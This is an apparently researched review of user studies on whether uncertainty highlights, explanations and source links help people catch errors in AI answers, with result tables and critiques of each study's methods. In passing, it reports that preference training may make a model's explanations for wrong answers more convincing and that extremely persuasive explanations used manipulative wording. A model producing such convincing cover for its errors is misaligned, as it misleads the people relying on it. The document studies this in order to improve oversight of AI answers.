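| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Final answer was right | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

Only word shading significantly raised or lowered overall agreement, and the effect was an increase. Agreement rose about as much for right answers (5.9 points) as for wrong ones (5.6 points), so the shading seems to have made people more accepting in general instead of helping them find errors. Because half of the AI's answers were wrong, the gain from accepting more right answers and the loss from accepting more wrong ones cancelled out. With an assistant that is right nine times in ten, the same shift would raise users' accuracy by almost five points, but so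 could anything else that makes people follow the AI more often, including exaggerated confidence.

The step-by-step scores left agreement unchanged but reduced outside checking. Participants who saw them clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group with no display, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a form of checking. The drop in searching may have been selective, which would be less worrying than if people had skipped checks they needed. People with the diagram searched on 33.9% of the questions the AI got wrong and only 15.7% of those it got right. Those without a display showed no significant difference.

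No display reliably changed accuracy. One reason may be that checking answers elsewhere didn't help much on these questions. One participant reported verifying answers carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half right. The uncertainty scores may also have been poor. To reproduce what current models provide, the researchers didn't select answers with good scores, and they note that such scores are often overconfident. If a model is overconfident, most words in a wrong answer will have little or no shading, which could reassure readers.

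The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused the differences, because each level also had its own scoring method and graphic. The word scores came from probabilities, while the other two displays used numbers that the model stated, with a further adjustment for the steps. The diagram also rearranged the answer into arguments for and against, which might have reduced checking even without any scores. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that each level needs its own method in practice, so using one method for all three would have produced unrealistic displays. The experiment therefore compares three plausible products. To isolate the effect of detail, researchers could score each claim in an answer, then show one group the individual scores and another group their average, with the same kind of shading for both.

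### Colouring every phrase

People tend to like seeing marks on an answer. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees. In the first, participants saw a question about Beyoncé's films, a source text to treat as accurate, and an answer that the researchers had written to be about half wrong. Participants rated the plain answer and then six versions that marked either phrases or single terms in one of three styles: colour on everything, from red for unsupported to green for supported; colour only on the doubtful parts; or a number on every part. The second experiment used a medical question and a human resources question.

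These are the average ratings, from 1 to 7, for the plain answer and three of the six marked versions:

| | Trust, first experiment | Ease of checking, first experiment | Trust, second experiment | Ease of checking, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 2.63 | 4.29 | 2.75 | 4.81 |
| Every phrase coloured | 3.31 | 4.74 | 3.67 | 5.03 |
| Only doubtful phrases coloured | 3.22 | 4.53 | 3.38 | 4.58 |
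| A number on every term | 3.54 | 4.32 | 2.94 | 3.57 |

Colouring every phrase raised trust significantly in both experiments, but it made checking feel significantly easier only in the first. Participants in the second experiment ranked it first of the seven versions by a clear margin. Marks on single terms did worse in that experiment, perhaps because there were more of them. The answer about films had ten marked terms, while the one about human resources had 39. One participant complained that the numbers made the text hard to read.

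These results don't show that participants caught more errors, because the researchers didn't ask them to find any or to decide whether to use the answer. All seven versions contained the same errors, yet people trusted the system more when they saw the marks. That may be reasonable, because a system that flags its own mistakes is more useful than one that doesn't. But the researchers set the scores by hand or by comparing the answer with a correct version, which a product wouldn't have. Participants never saw inaccurate marks, so the ratings can't show whether they would have noticed them. The ratings of how easy the answer was to check are also ambiguous, because checking feels easy to someone who believes the colours and doesn't read the source.

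In Do and colleagues' experiments, people who had at first thought the answer accurate trusted the system less after seeing the marks, and everyone else trusted it more. Do and colleagues see this as a sign of better-calibrated trust, but only 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second had thought the answer accurate. Their drop in trust may also partly reflect the tendency of people who give unusually high ratings to give lower ones the next time, whatever they see in between.

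Users' ratings can be a poor guide to how many errors they catch, as Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) found in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*. They asked 120 people to use a GPT-3 search assistant to choose between pairs of cars by weighing cargo space against length. One group saw plain answers. A second saw measurements marked in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw the other measurements marked in green. The first two choices were routine, but in the third, the assistant's first reply usually contained a wrong, low-confidence measurement.

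| | No marks | Red only | Red and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right car in the third task | 26% | 53% | 58% |
| Rated reliability of the results (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

Both kinds of marking roughly doubled accuracy, but the differences in rated reliability were not statistically significant, so a team that collected only ratings would have missed the benefit. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared several ways to improve reliance on language models, and uncertainty highlighting was the only one that participants rated significantly below plain answers in every category. How much people like the marks therefore depends on the design, and is a poor guide to whether the marks work.

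The marks in the car experiment worked because they led people to ask again. Among participants who began the third task by asking for the full comparison, 15 of the 31 whose answers had marks asked a meaningful follow-up question, compared with 2 of the 19 whose answers did not. Asking again was likely to produce the right number because the researchers had given the assistant the true measurements for every query except the first one in the third task. A real assistant might repeat its mistake, and the user would then need another source.

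### What should a mark tell the user?

The red marks in the car experiment came from word probabilities, but similar marks didn't help programmers. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, gave 30 programmers three short Python tasks. For each task, OpenAI's Codex model had written code that contained errors, and participants had ten minutes to correct it. They did one task with no marks, one with marks on the code the model had given the lowest probabilities, and one with marks on the code programmers were most likely to edit. Both sets of marks covered about 200 characters in total.

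| | No marks | Low-probability code | Code likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Automatic tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of the marks (1 to 7) | | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Participants were significantly faster when the marks showed code likely to be edited than when they showed low-probability code. They also added fewer characters with the edit marks than with no marks. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

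A task on converting numbers to base 7 shows why the two kinds of mark differed. The code added an unwanted "0" to every result, and deleting that character was enough to pass the tests. The marks for likely edits highlighted only the "0". The low-probability marks were on words such as "class", "if" and "return", all of which were correct. A model often gives a low probability to the start of a new block of code or the name of a new variable, because many continuations would work equally well. One programmer called these marks "noise" because there were so many, and ignored them.

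Marking code that was likely to be edited led programmers to edit it more often. They left it unchanged 54% of the time without marks and 35% of the time with them. They left low-probability code unchanged 77% of the time without marks and 74% with them, so marking it made little difference.

The marks for likely edits were close to an answer key because they were based on corrections to the same code. For each task, six programmers from a separate group of nine had corrected the code, and the researchers marked whatever at least four of the six had changed. A product would have to predict edits to new code, perhaps from records of its users' past edits. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that a system that learns from such records will not mark the kinds of mistake that programmers usually overlook.

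Word probabilities probably worked better for cars because the researchers marked only measurements. A variable can have many good names, so a low probability for one name may only mean that others would work too. A particular car has one correct length, so a low probability for that number suggests it may be wrong. The marks also appeared on exactly the figures participants needed to make their choice.

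A product should mark the parts of an answer that the user needs to act on. A programmer needs to know what to change, and a voter needs to know which facts to look up. Marking the words that the model found hard to predict helps only when those also tend to be the words the user needs to change or look up.

Highlighting relevant facts has a similar limitation. In *What Else Do I Need to Know?* (2023), people used background information to judge a model's answers. Highlighting the supporting facts in that information didn't help them assess wrong answers critically. When they misjudged an answer, they were almost as confident with the highlights (3.86) as without them (3.89).

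Microsoft's library of design examples has an entry for each approach. *Visual uncertainty highlighting* covers marks on code that programmers are likely to edit, and *Uncertainty highlighting* covers marks on improbable words, with the car experiment as its source. In both entries, Microsoft warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises teams to test them with their own users.

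### A short list of things to check

Even when the marks are accurate, a long answer can have more doubtful parts than users have time to check. Mei and colleagues' system, U-Lens, ranks these parts by priority. For each one, it describes what might be wrong and suggests what to do, such as searching the web or asking another model. It can also point out inconsistencies between two sentences, such as conflicting dates, which shading single words would not reveal.

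Mei and colleagues tested U-Lens with 18 people, who each checked two long answers before passing them on to an imaginary teammate. They used U-Lens for one answer, and for the other they saw a label on every sentence showing low, medium or high estimated support. They could make only five checks per answer.

| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on text with no error (of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
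| Right judgements about the text checked | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Total time (minutes) | 28.8 | 22.3 |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0 to 5) | 2.8 | 3.6 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in right judgements. U-Lens clearly helped people choose what to check, but it may not have helped them decide whether a claim was true once they had looked it up.

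Both displays took their scores from the same statistical model, apart from U-Lens's scores for tensions within the text, so much of the benefit probably came from the presentation. But U-Lens changed several parts of the presentation at once, including the size of the marked units, the ranking, the descriptions and the suggested actions. The interviews suggest that the ranking mattered, since 16 of the 18 participants said they used the list, scores and highlights to decide where to look first. The suggested actions seem to have mattered less, since people took the main suggestion in 43 of 90 checks, though some who chose their own method said the system had helped them word their question. Eight participants found the descriptions too long or repetitive.

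Mei and colleagues also did not measure how many of the answer's errors people found, only how many checks found real errors. The difference would matter to a user of long answers, because a list could contain only real errors and still omit the most serious one.

### Does unmarked text come to look verified?

People may assume that unmarked text is correct because they are used to spelling checkers, which underline only what looks wrong. But text can also go unmarked because its score fell just short of the threshold, because the system can't assess that kind of claim, or because the model is confidently wrong. If the voter's assistant is confidently wrong about the deadline, faint shading on the opening hours might make the unmarked deadline look checked. Highlights also can't show that something is missing, such as an exception to the registration rules.

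Some users assume that unmarked text is correct. Several of the programmers told Vasconcelos and colleagues that they took a lack of highlights to mean the code was correct. One U-Lens user, commenting on an error in an unmarked sentence, said "there is no way I would verify that sentence", and another admitted not reading the unmarked text very carefully. But a third said that, when not in a hurry, they spent extra effort on the unmarked parts in case the system had missed something.

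None of these studies directly measured whether marks make people miss more errors in unmarked text. A direct test would put known errors there and compare how often people catch them with and without marks elsewhere in the answer.

The programming experiment seems at first to provide such evidence. When the code likely to be edited had marks, 87.1% of the unmarked code survived unchanged, compared with 79.3% of all the code when there were no marks. But the second figure includes the faulty code that would otherwise have had marks. The published averages imply that the marks covered about 23% of the code units. Without marks, those units survived 53.5% of the time, so the survival rate for the rest must have been about

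(79.3% − 0.23 × 53.5%) / 0.77 ≈ 87%

Programmers therefore left this code unedited about equally often in both conditions. This rough estimate does not suggest that the marks made them neglect it, but it is based on edits, not missed errors.

The base 7 task came closer to a real test, because the code also failed to handle one special case that neither the marks nor the automatic tests could reveal. Three of the nine programmers who had marks for likely edits submitted code with this flaw, compared with three of the ten who had low-probability marks and two of the eleven who had no marks. These numbers are too small to show a difference.

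Other results don't support the worry either. In the car experiment, people who saw marks asked follow-up questions about a correct answer in 5 of 24 cases, compared with 2 of 19 for people who didn't, so a lack of red didn't obviously stop them from checking. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people seemed to become more careful with wrong answers that had no hedge. But the hedges in that study applied to whole answers, and readers may treat an unmarked sentence within a marked answer differently.

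Colouring every phrase avoids blank areas, but readers may take green as a sign of verification even more readily than they would a lack of colour. The green can also be wrong. *HoT* (2025) presents a method that highlights the facts an answer relies on. A second language model rated how trustworthy each highlight was, and gave its highest rating to 79.2% of the highlights in right answers and 73.0% of those in wrong ones. If a product showed the highest rating as green, most highlights in wrong answers would be green.

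If marks led users to neglect the unmarked text, the harm would depend on how many errors the marks cover. Suppose users catch 40% of errors in a plain answer and 80% of marked errors. If the marks cover half of all errors, users catch 40% of the total from the marked errors alone, so any unmarked error they notice is a gain. If the marks cover only 30% of errors, users catch 24% of the total that way and must also catch about 23% of the unmarked errors to reach 40%.

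## Do explanations help people catch errors?

Marks show users where an answer may be wrong, but not why. An explanation can show why if its reason doesn't fit the answer. Suppose the assistant tells the voter that the deadline is 5 October because registration closes 22 days before the election on 3 November. A voter who counts back reaches 12 October and finds both the error and the right date. But the assistant could just as fluently say that registration closes 29 days before the election. That reason fits 5 October, so only a voter who already knew the rule would see that it was false.

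Early studies seemed to show that explanations improve people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those studies was more accurate than people were, whether they worked alone or with its help. In one study, accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews was 51% for people alone, 75% for people helped by the AI and its explanations, and 87% for the AI alone. The explanations may have helped only by making people follow the AI more often, as exaggerated confidence can.

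Bansal and colleagues chose questions that people and the AI answered about equally well. Participants either judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Every display showed the AI's answer and confidence, and some added an explanation. The explanations highlighted the phrases that supported the answer in reviews and gave a short argument, based on a test-preparation book, for logic questions. About 100 people used each display.

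People working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks, which were beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions. Adding explanations to the AI's confidence did not significantly improve accuracy. On beer reviews, people were 89% accurate when shown confidence alone and 88% accurate when also shown highlights supporting the AI's answer. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on book reviews, people shown explanations were 5 percentage points more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most people found those reviews easy, and may have learned to ignore the AI after seeing it make obvious mistakes.

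Few participants used the explanations to check the AI's answer. Of the participants whose comments mentioned using explanations, 17% of those judging reviews and 2% of those answering logic questions said they had used them this way. Those judging reviews more often used the highlights to skim the text faster.

Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the AI's second choice whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those answers, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. Even in the half of the reviews where the AI was less confident, it was right on 18 out of 25, so doubting its answers in general did little to help.

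### Picture puzzles and logic questions

The written explanations in that experiment came from people, because no software of the time could produce reasonable ones for logic questions. *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations by language models in three experiments with university students. In the first, 27 students solved visual puzzles, each a three-by-three grid of shapes with one panel missing. They chose an answer, saw the AI's answer and could change their own, then saw an explanation and could change their answer again. The explanation was either a text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heat map showing which parts of the image had most affected another model's answer.

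| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Students became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. Cohen and colleagues also examined the 206 cases where a student's first answer had differed from the AI's. When the AI was wrong, the share of students' answers that were right was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, the share fell from 64.8% to 62.0%, or about three answers.

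Students always saw the explanation last, after thinking about the puzzle twice, which gave it less chance to change their minds than in a product that shows the answer and explanation together. No comparison group took a third look without an explanation, so some of the rise in confidence may have come from the extra look.

The second experiment avoided this problem by showing each of 100 new students only one display. Each student solved ten puzzles, and the AI was right on six.

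| Display | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 24.6% |
| AI's answer | 53.5% |
| AI's answer and heat map | 55.0% |
| AI's answer and written explanation | 57.0% |
| AI's answer and a probability for each option | 60.5% |

Students who saw written explanations agreed with 84.2% of the AI's right answers and recovered from 16.2% of its errors. Those who saw probabilities agreed with 75.8% of the right answers and recovered from 37.5% of the errors. Each group had only 20 people, who faced four wrong answers each, so the recovery rates represent 13 and 30 recoveries out of 80. The differences in error recovery between the displays were not statistically significant (p = .055).

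In the first version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues stated that explanations substantially suppressed people's ability to recover from errors, and that probabilities led to significantly higher accuracy and error recovery. In the revised version, they call the advantage of probabilities descriptive and conclude that no form of support was best across tasks. This weaker claim fits the data better. They also selected the ten puzzles separately for each kind of support, to keep the AI's accuracy at 60%, so some groups may have had easier puzzles.

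The probabilities contained information that students didn't fully use. Cohen and colleagues applied a simple rule to the answers of the 20 students who had seen the probabilities: accept the AI's answer if its top two options are more than 10 percentage points apart, and otherwise keep the student's answer. With this rule, 69.5% of the answers would have been right, compared with the students' own 60.5%. They set the threshold before looking at how the students performed, but have not tested the rule on a new group.

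The third experiment gave the opposite result for explanations. Eighty students answered ten LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which again answered six correctly. One group saw the model's explanations, another saw expert explanations from Bansal and colleagues' study, and a third saw the model's stated probability for each option.

| | AI's answer only | With model's explanations | With expert explanations | With probabilities |
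|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with correct advice | 62.5% | 89.2% | 68.3% | 55.0% |
| Error recovery | 27.5% | 47.5% | 36.2% | 35.0% |
| Right answers | 48.5% | 72.5% | 55.5% | 47.0% |

Students with the model's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. Their accuracy was well above the AI's 60%. No group worked without AI, so the experiment can't show whether students did better with it than they would have alone. This is still the best result for explanations among these experiments.

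The gain in accuracy is better established than the gain in error recovery. Each group again had 20 people. The paper reports the same test statistic for both measures (H = 22.30), which is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so at least one of the two is probably a mistake. The comparison with probabilities is also weak evidence about good confidence scores, because ChatGPT-5 often stated a very high probability for a wrong answer.

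Cohen and colleagues argue that trust and perceived clarity predict performance poorly, but their later experiments only weakly support this. In the puzzle experiment, students rated the probability display highest for clarity and trust, and students were also most accurate with it. The same was true of the model's explanations in the LSAT experiment. The first experiment is better evidence because confidence rose while accuracy did not.

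### Does persuasive wording matter?

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026) tested whether people's decisions depend on how forcefully a language model explains its answer. The 320 participants judged either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person's income was above a certain level. They saw a table of facts, such as the student's study time and absences, along with GPT-4o's prediction. A quarter of them saw the prediction alone. The others also saw an explanation that the model had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

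The researchers expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance and lower accuracy, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays. People followed the AI's predictions more often when they saw explanations than when they saw the prediction alone, but the increase was statistically significant only for neutral explanations. Reliance levelled off with extremely persuasive explanations, perhaps because their exaggerated and manipulative language put people off.

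In an exploratory analysis, people who saw no explanation followed right predictions noticeably more often than wrong ones. Explanations increased acceptance of wrong predictions at least as much as acceptance of right ones, so this gap did not widen and may have narrowed. That may be why the extra reliance did not improve accuracy. Bansal and colleagues found a similar pattern with beer reviews and logic questions.

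However, the experiment can't rule out a small gain or loss. The AI was right about 70% of the time. If explanations made people five percentage points more likely to accept both right and wrong predictions, their accuracy would rise by only about two points, which would be hard to detect with 40 people for each combination of task and display.

Two other results suggested that persuasion didn't help. People took longer to decide after reading extremely persuasive explanations, even though timing began only once the full text had appeared. About 23% of people were more accurate than the AI when given persuasive explanations, compared with about 31% when given neutral ones or none, though this difference could be due to chance.

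### Is the answer easier to check than to work out?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer, which could reconcile these results. Its main example is a maze. A person who sees only an AI's verdict that the maze has a way out must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, which may take much less time than searching for a route.

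Even an inaccurate AI can help a person who easily recognises right answers. Fok and Weld imagine someone who is right 80% of the time alone and has an AI that is right 10% of the time. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, they can accept those answers and work out the rest themselves, and they will be right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of the time.

Most explanations don't make it easy to check an AI's answer. If an AI calls a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the highlights may be accurate even though the review ends by calling the film terrible. Someone who reads only the highlights gets a plausible reason for a wrong answer. Highlighting works well for factual questions. If the question is where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm is enough to check the answer.

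The AI may give a correct answer with a faulty explanation, and a careful reader who notices the fault might then reject the answer. A reader who avoids this mistake still has to solve the problem from scratch to check the answer.

Whether people can check an answer is separate from whether the explanation is true to the model. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, meaning how closely it reflects the model's computation, from its usefulness to people. Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness matters little for a single decision. For example, a route through a maze is equally easy to check however the AI found it. A complete list of a large model's internal numbers would be faithful but useless to most people.

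As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In five, they judged that the explanation let people verify the answer, and all five showed complementary performance. In the other 24, they judged that it did not, and only three of those showed complementary performance. People in those three did equally well with just the AI's answer and confidence. However, Fok and Weld made these judgements when the results were already known. The evidence would be stronger if people who hadn't seen the results had rated how easy each explanation was to check.

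*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes and experimentally tests a related account, in which people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they gain from being right. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking much easier than solving the task, and if being right is worth the remaining effort.

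In five experiments with 731 people in total, participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. The researchers simulated an AI that was usually right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its route went through a wall. They varied the effort of the task, the effort of checking and the reward:

| What changed | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|
| Highlighted route in a small or medium maze | No clear change |
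| Highlighted route in a large maze | Lower |
| Route written as "left, up, right" | No clear change compared with no route |
| Route that turned blue after crossing a wall | None of the 15 participants overrelied |
| 50 cents for each right answer instead of 1 cent | Lower |

The written and highlighted routes contained the same information, so the difference in effort probably explains why only the highlighted route helped. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted that highlighting would also reduce overreliance in medium mazes, but it did not. A highlighted route may need to save users a lot of work before it changes their behaviour.

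The mazes also suited explanations better than language tools usually do. Every wrong answer came with a visible mistake, the crossed wall, which people could recognise without special knowledge. A chatbot's false reason is often not visibly wrong. The voter who reads that registration closes 29 days before the election would have to look up the rule to check it, and the explanation doesn't make that easier.

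### How well does this account fit newer results?

The results for picture puzzles fit this well. Claude's explanations described shapes and patterns in words, so students had to match each sentence to the grid, which may have taken nearly as much effort as solving the puzzle. Cohen and colleagues similarly suggest that turning verbal explanations back into images puts extra demands on the reader.

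The predictions of grades and income also fit this pattern. Whether a student passes depends partly on things that aren't in the table, so no explanation based on the table can show for certain that a prediction is right. GPT-4o's explanation mostly interpreted facts that people could already see. Laziness is less likely to be why it didn't help, because the text appeared word by word and people couldn't answer until it was complete.

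The LSAT results are harder to interpret. Checking a short statement about an argument is probably easier than analysing the argument from scratch, which would explain why ChatGPT-5's explanations helped. But these explanations also covered every answer option, whereas those for the picture puzzles covered only the AI's choice. A student could therefore read something useful about the right option even when the AI chose a wrong one. Fok and Weld had predicted such an effect. They suggested that if someone had to find the nearest of three exits, drawing a route to one exit wouldn't help much, but drawing the shortest route to each would.

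Explaining more options doesn't always help. Bansal and colleagues found no significant gain on LSAT questions from explaining the AI's top two choices. The content of the explanations may matter more than the number of options explained. Bansal and colleagues wrote a justification for each option, including the wrong ones. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 to describe each option and how it related to the argument, which could reveal that an option was irrelevant. This might also explain why the model's explanations worked better than the expert ones in the same experiment.

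The cost-benefit account suggests another reason for the difference between the two studies. Cohen and colleagues paid their students 10 Israeli shekels for each right answer, several times the 30 cents that Bansal and colleagues paid, so the students had more reason to read carefully. But Cohen and colleagues paid the same amount for every display, so payment can't explain why one kind of explanation did better than another in their experiment.

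Their LSAT and puzzle experiments also used different models, explanations and students, and they acknowledge they can't separate the effects of these factors. A cleaner test would use the same LSAT questions for two groups, showing one an explanation of the AI's choice and the other explanations of all the options. Researchers could also time people checking the explanations and solving the questions alone. If the effort account is right, explanations should help most where they save the most time.

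Explanations also help less when people can already judge an answer themselves. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked 19 students to judge whether a language model's answers to competition maths problems were right. The students were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answers and 80.9% when they also saw the model's working. This difference could be due to chance, but the working clearly didn't bring a large gain. In the same test, language models that had to judge without reasoning first improved from 55.0% to 84.8% when they saw the working, because it gave them steps they hadn't worked out themselves.

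Zhu and colleagues then used language models as judges to compare explanations on a larger scale. They sorted answers into four groups, by whether the answer was right and whether a judge had assessed it correctly without an explanation. They averaged the judges' accuracy with the explanation across the four groups, so that a judge that accepted every answer would score only 0.5.

By this measure, more accurate models often wrote less useful explanations, mainly because their errors were harder to spot. Training can also make explanations less useful. Post-training one small open model on people's preferences reduced the judges' accuracy on a group of wrong answers to school maths problems from 71.7% to 60.2%. All of these answers had already fooled the judges when shown without an explanation. The training may have made the model's explanations for wrong answers more convincing.

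These larger comparisons show how explanations affect language models, but people may respond differently. The judges agreed only moderately with the students. Still, the results suggest that explanations won't automatically become better safeguards as models improve. New information helped the judges find errors, whether it was inconsistencies with the model's other attempts at a maths problem or the results of an outside fact-check. Rewording explanations or adding calibrated expressions of confidence did not help. An explanation based only on what led the model to a wrong answer is likely to lack the fact that would expose the error.

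The fact needed to check an answer about a document is often in the document itself. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three ways to help people check such answers: the document alone, the document with relevant passages, and the document with a language model's explanation. Passages and explanations both made checking more efficient without lowering overall accuracy. But people relied on the AI more when they had explanations and less when they had passages, and explanations were associated with poorer detection of the AI's errors. The explanations also recommended a decision, which people could accept without comparing the answer with the document themselves.

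### Explaining the system's doubt

Most explanations give reasons to believe the system's answer. An alternative is to explain why the system is unsure, which might draw attention to weak points. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in a fact-checking experiment. An open language model, Qwen2.5-14B, judged whether eight claims were true, based on two documents for each, and got half of them right. Participants saw its verdict and a certainty percentage, and could click to open the documents. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

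The 208 participants were divided into three groups. The first saw an explanation of the verdict that summarised the relevant evidence. The second saw an explanation of the certainty score, which covered where the claim and the documents agreed or conflicted and how this affected the score. The third saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and the percentage.

| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
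|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened both documents for every claim | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Rated helpfulness of explanations (1 to 5) | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.8 |

People who saw explanations of uncertainty used the verdicts least often, whether right or wrong, but the type of explanation made no significant difference to reliance. The gap between the first two rows is similar in each group, at 37 to 39 points. Neither kind of explanation clearly helped people tell right verdicts from wrong ones, although people found both more helpful than the bare restatement.

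The documents probably explain most of this result. Participants said they had based 68% of their decisions on the evidence, more than on any other source of information. Only three people never opened a document. In a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues on explanations with sources, by contrast, people rarely followed the links to outside sources. Warren and colleagues suggest that reading the evidence in the same window took less effort. This fits the cost-benefit account, because people can check a claim with little effort when they can open a short document next to it.

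Far fewer people opened every document when they had an explanation, yet they made decisions of about the same quality. The explanations quoted or summarised the relevant parts of the documents, so they may have saved people some reading without much harm to their decisions. Skipping documents could be riskier when they are long, because readers would find it harder to notice that an explanation had left something out. People who trusted the system more also tended to use its explanations more and the evidence less, so the people most likely to accept an error may also check for errors least.

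The task made caution unusually easy, because people who rejected a verdict only had to say that more research was needed, not find the right verdict. The experiment therefore measures whether people accepted wrong verdicts, but not whether they could correct them. All three groups also had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how explanations of uncertainty would work in a product that doesn't provide the documents.

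Those explanations were also hard to follow, and some participants called them contradictory or confusing. For example, one claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as people had spent building it. The model classified this as false, with 31% certainty. The headline of one document denied that a professor had made the claim. The explanation correctly described the headline as contradicting the claim, but it also treated the words quoted in the headline as agreement, and gave this as a reason for lower certainty. Readers could see the mistake if they opened the document, but those who relied on the explanation would have had a bad reason to doubt a verdict that the evidence supported.

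## How can a product get people to check an answer?

Few products can put a short document next to every answer, as the fact-checking experiment did, but many now add links to sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such links help people reject wrong answers, and compared them with explanations.

The researchers first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. In 11 cases, a participant reached the right answer despite a wrong one from ChatGPT, and in seven of those the participant had checked a source. For the main experiment, 308 people in the United States answered eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered every question and was wrong half the time. Some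 of its answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the AI was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
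| Right final answers overall | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Confidence when the AI was wrong (1 to 7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the benefit on wrong answers. Sources also raised people's confidence when the AI was wrong, and several participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible.

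People who saw only the answer accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test had answered correctly. The wrong answer to these questions usually looked more plausible. People would need sources less on easier questions.

Contradictions within an explanation also make people less likely to accept a wrong answer. In three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, the facts contradicted the answer. For example, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts only about half of them there. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance and in only three questions,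 and the wrong answers to those questions may also have been easier to spot. Still, the result supports tools such as U-Lens that point out conflicting statements.

### Who opens the links?

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. Another 45 opened at least one on all four questions that had links, and the other 74 did so on some of the four. Participants opened a source in 318 of 1,232 cases (26%). They spent about twice as long on a question when they opened a source (2.1 minutes, compared with 1.1).

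When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open them and 19.5% for people without links. Participants chose whether to click, so part of the difference may be because more careful people opened sources. Almost two thirds of those who opened a source still answered wrongly. The researchers had collected the links by asking a search assistant why the AI's answer was right, so some pages may not have contained the fact that would disprove it.

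In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded how people checked answers in a more natural setting. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, a chatbot that answered three of them correctly, and a button that opened a web search. A browser extension logged the pages they visited. The chatbot always linked to its sources, but those links accounted for only 1% of visits to pages other than AI tools. Most of the other visits came from people's own searches.

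Participants' decisions to check depended more on their attitudes, such as their general trust in chatbots, than on the particular answer. Some checked everything and others checked nothing, which fits the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where the largest groups either never opened sources or always did. Designers therefore can't assume that users will check more when an answer needs it.

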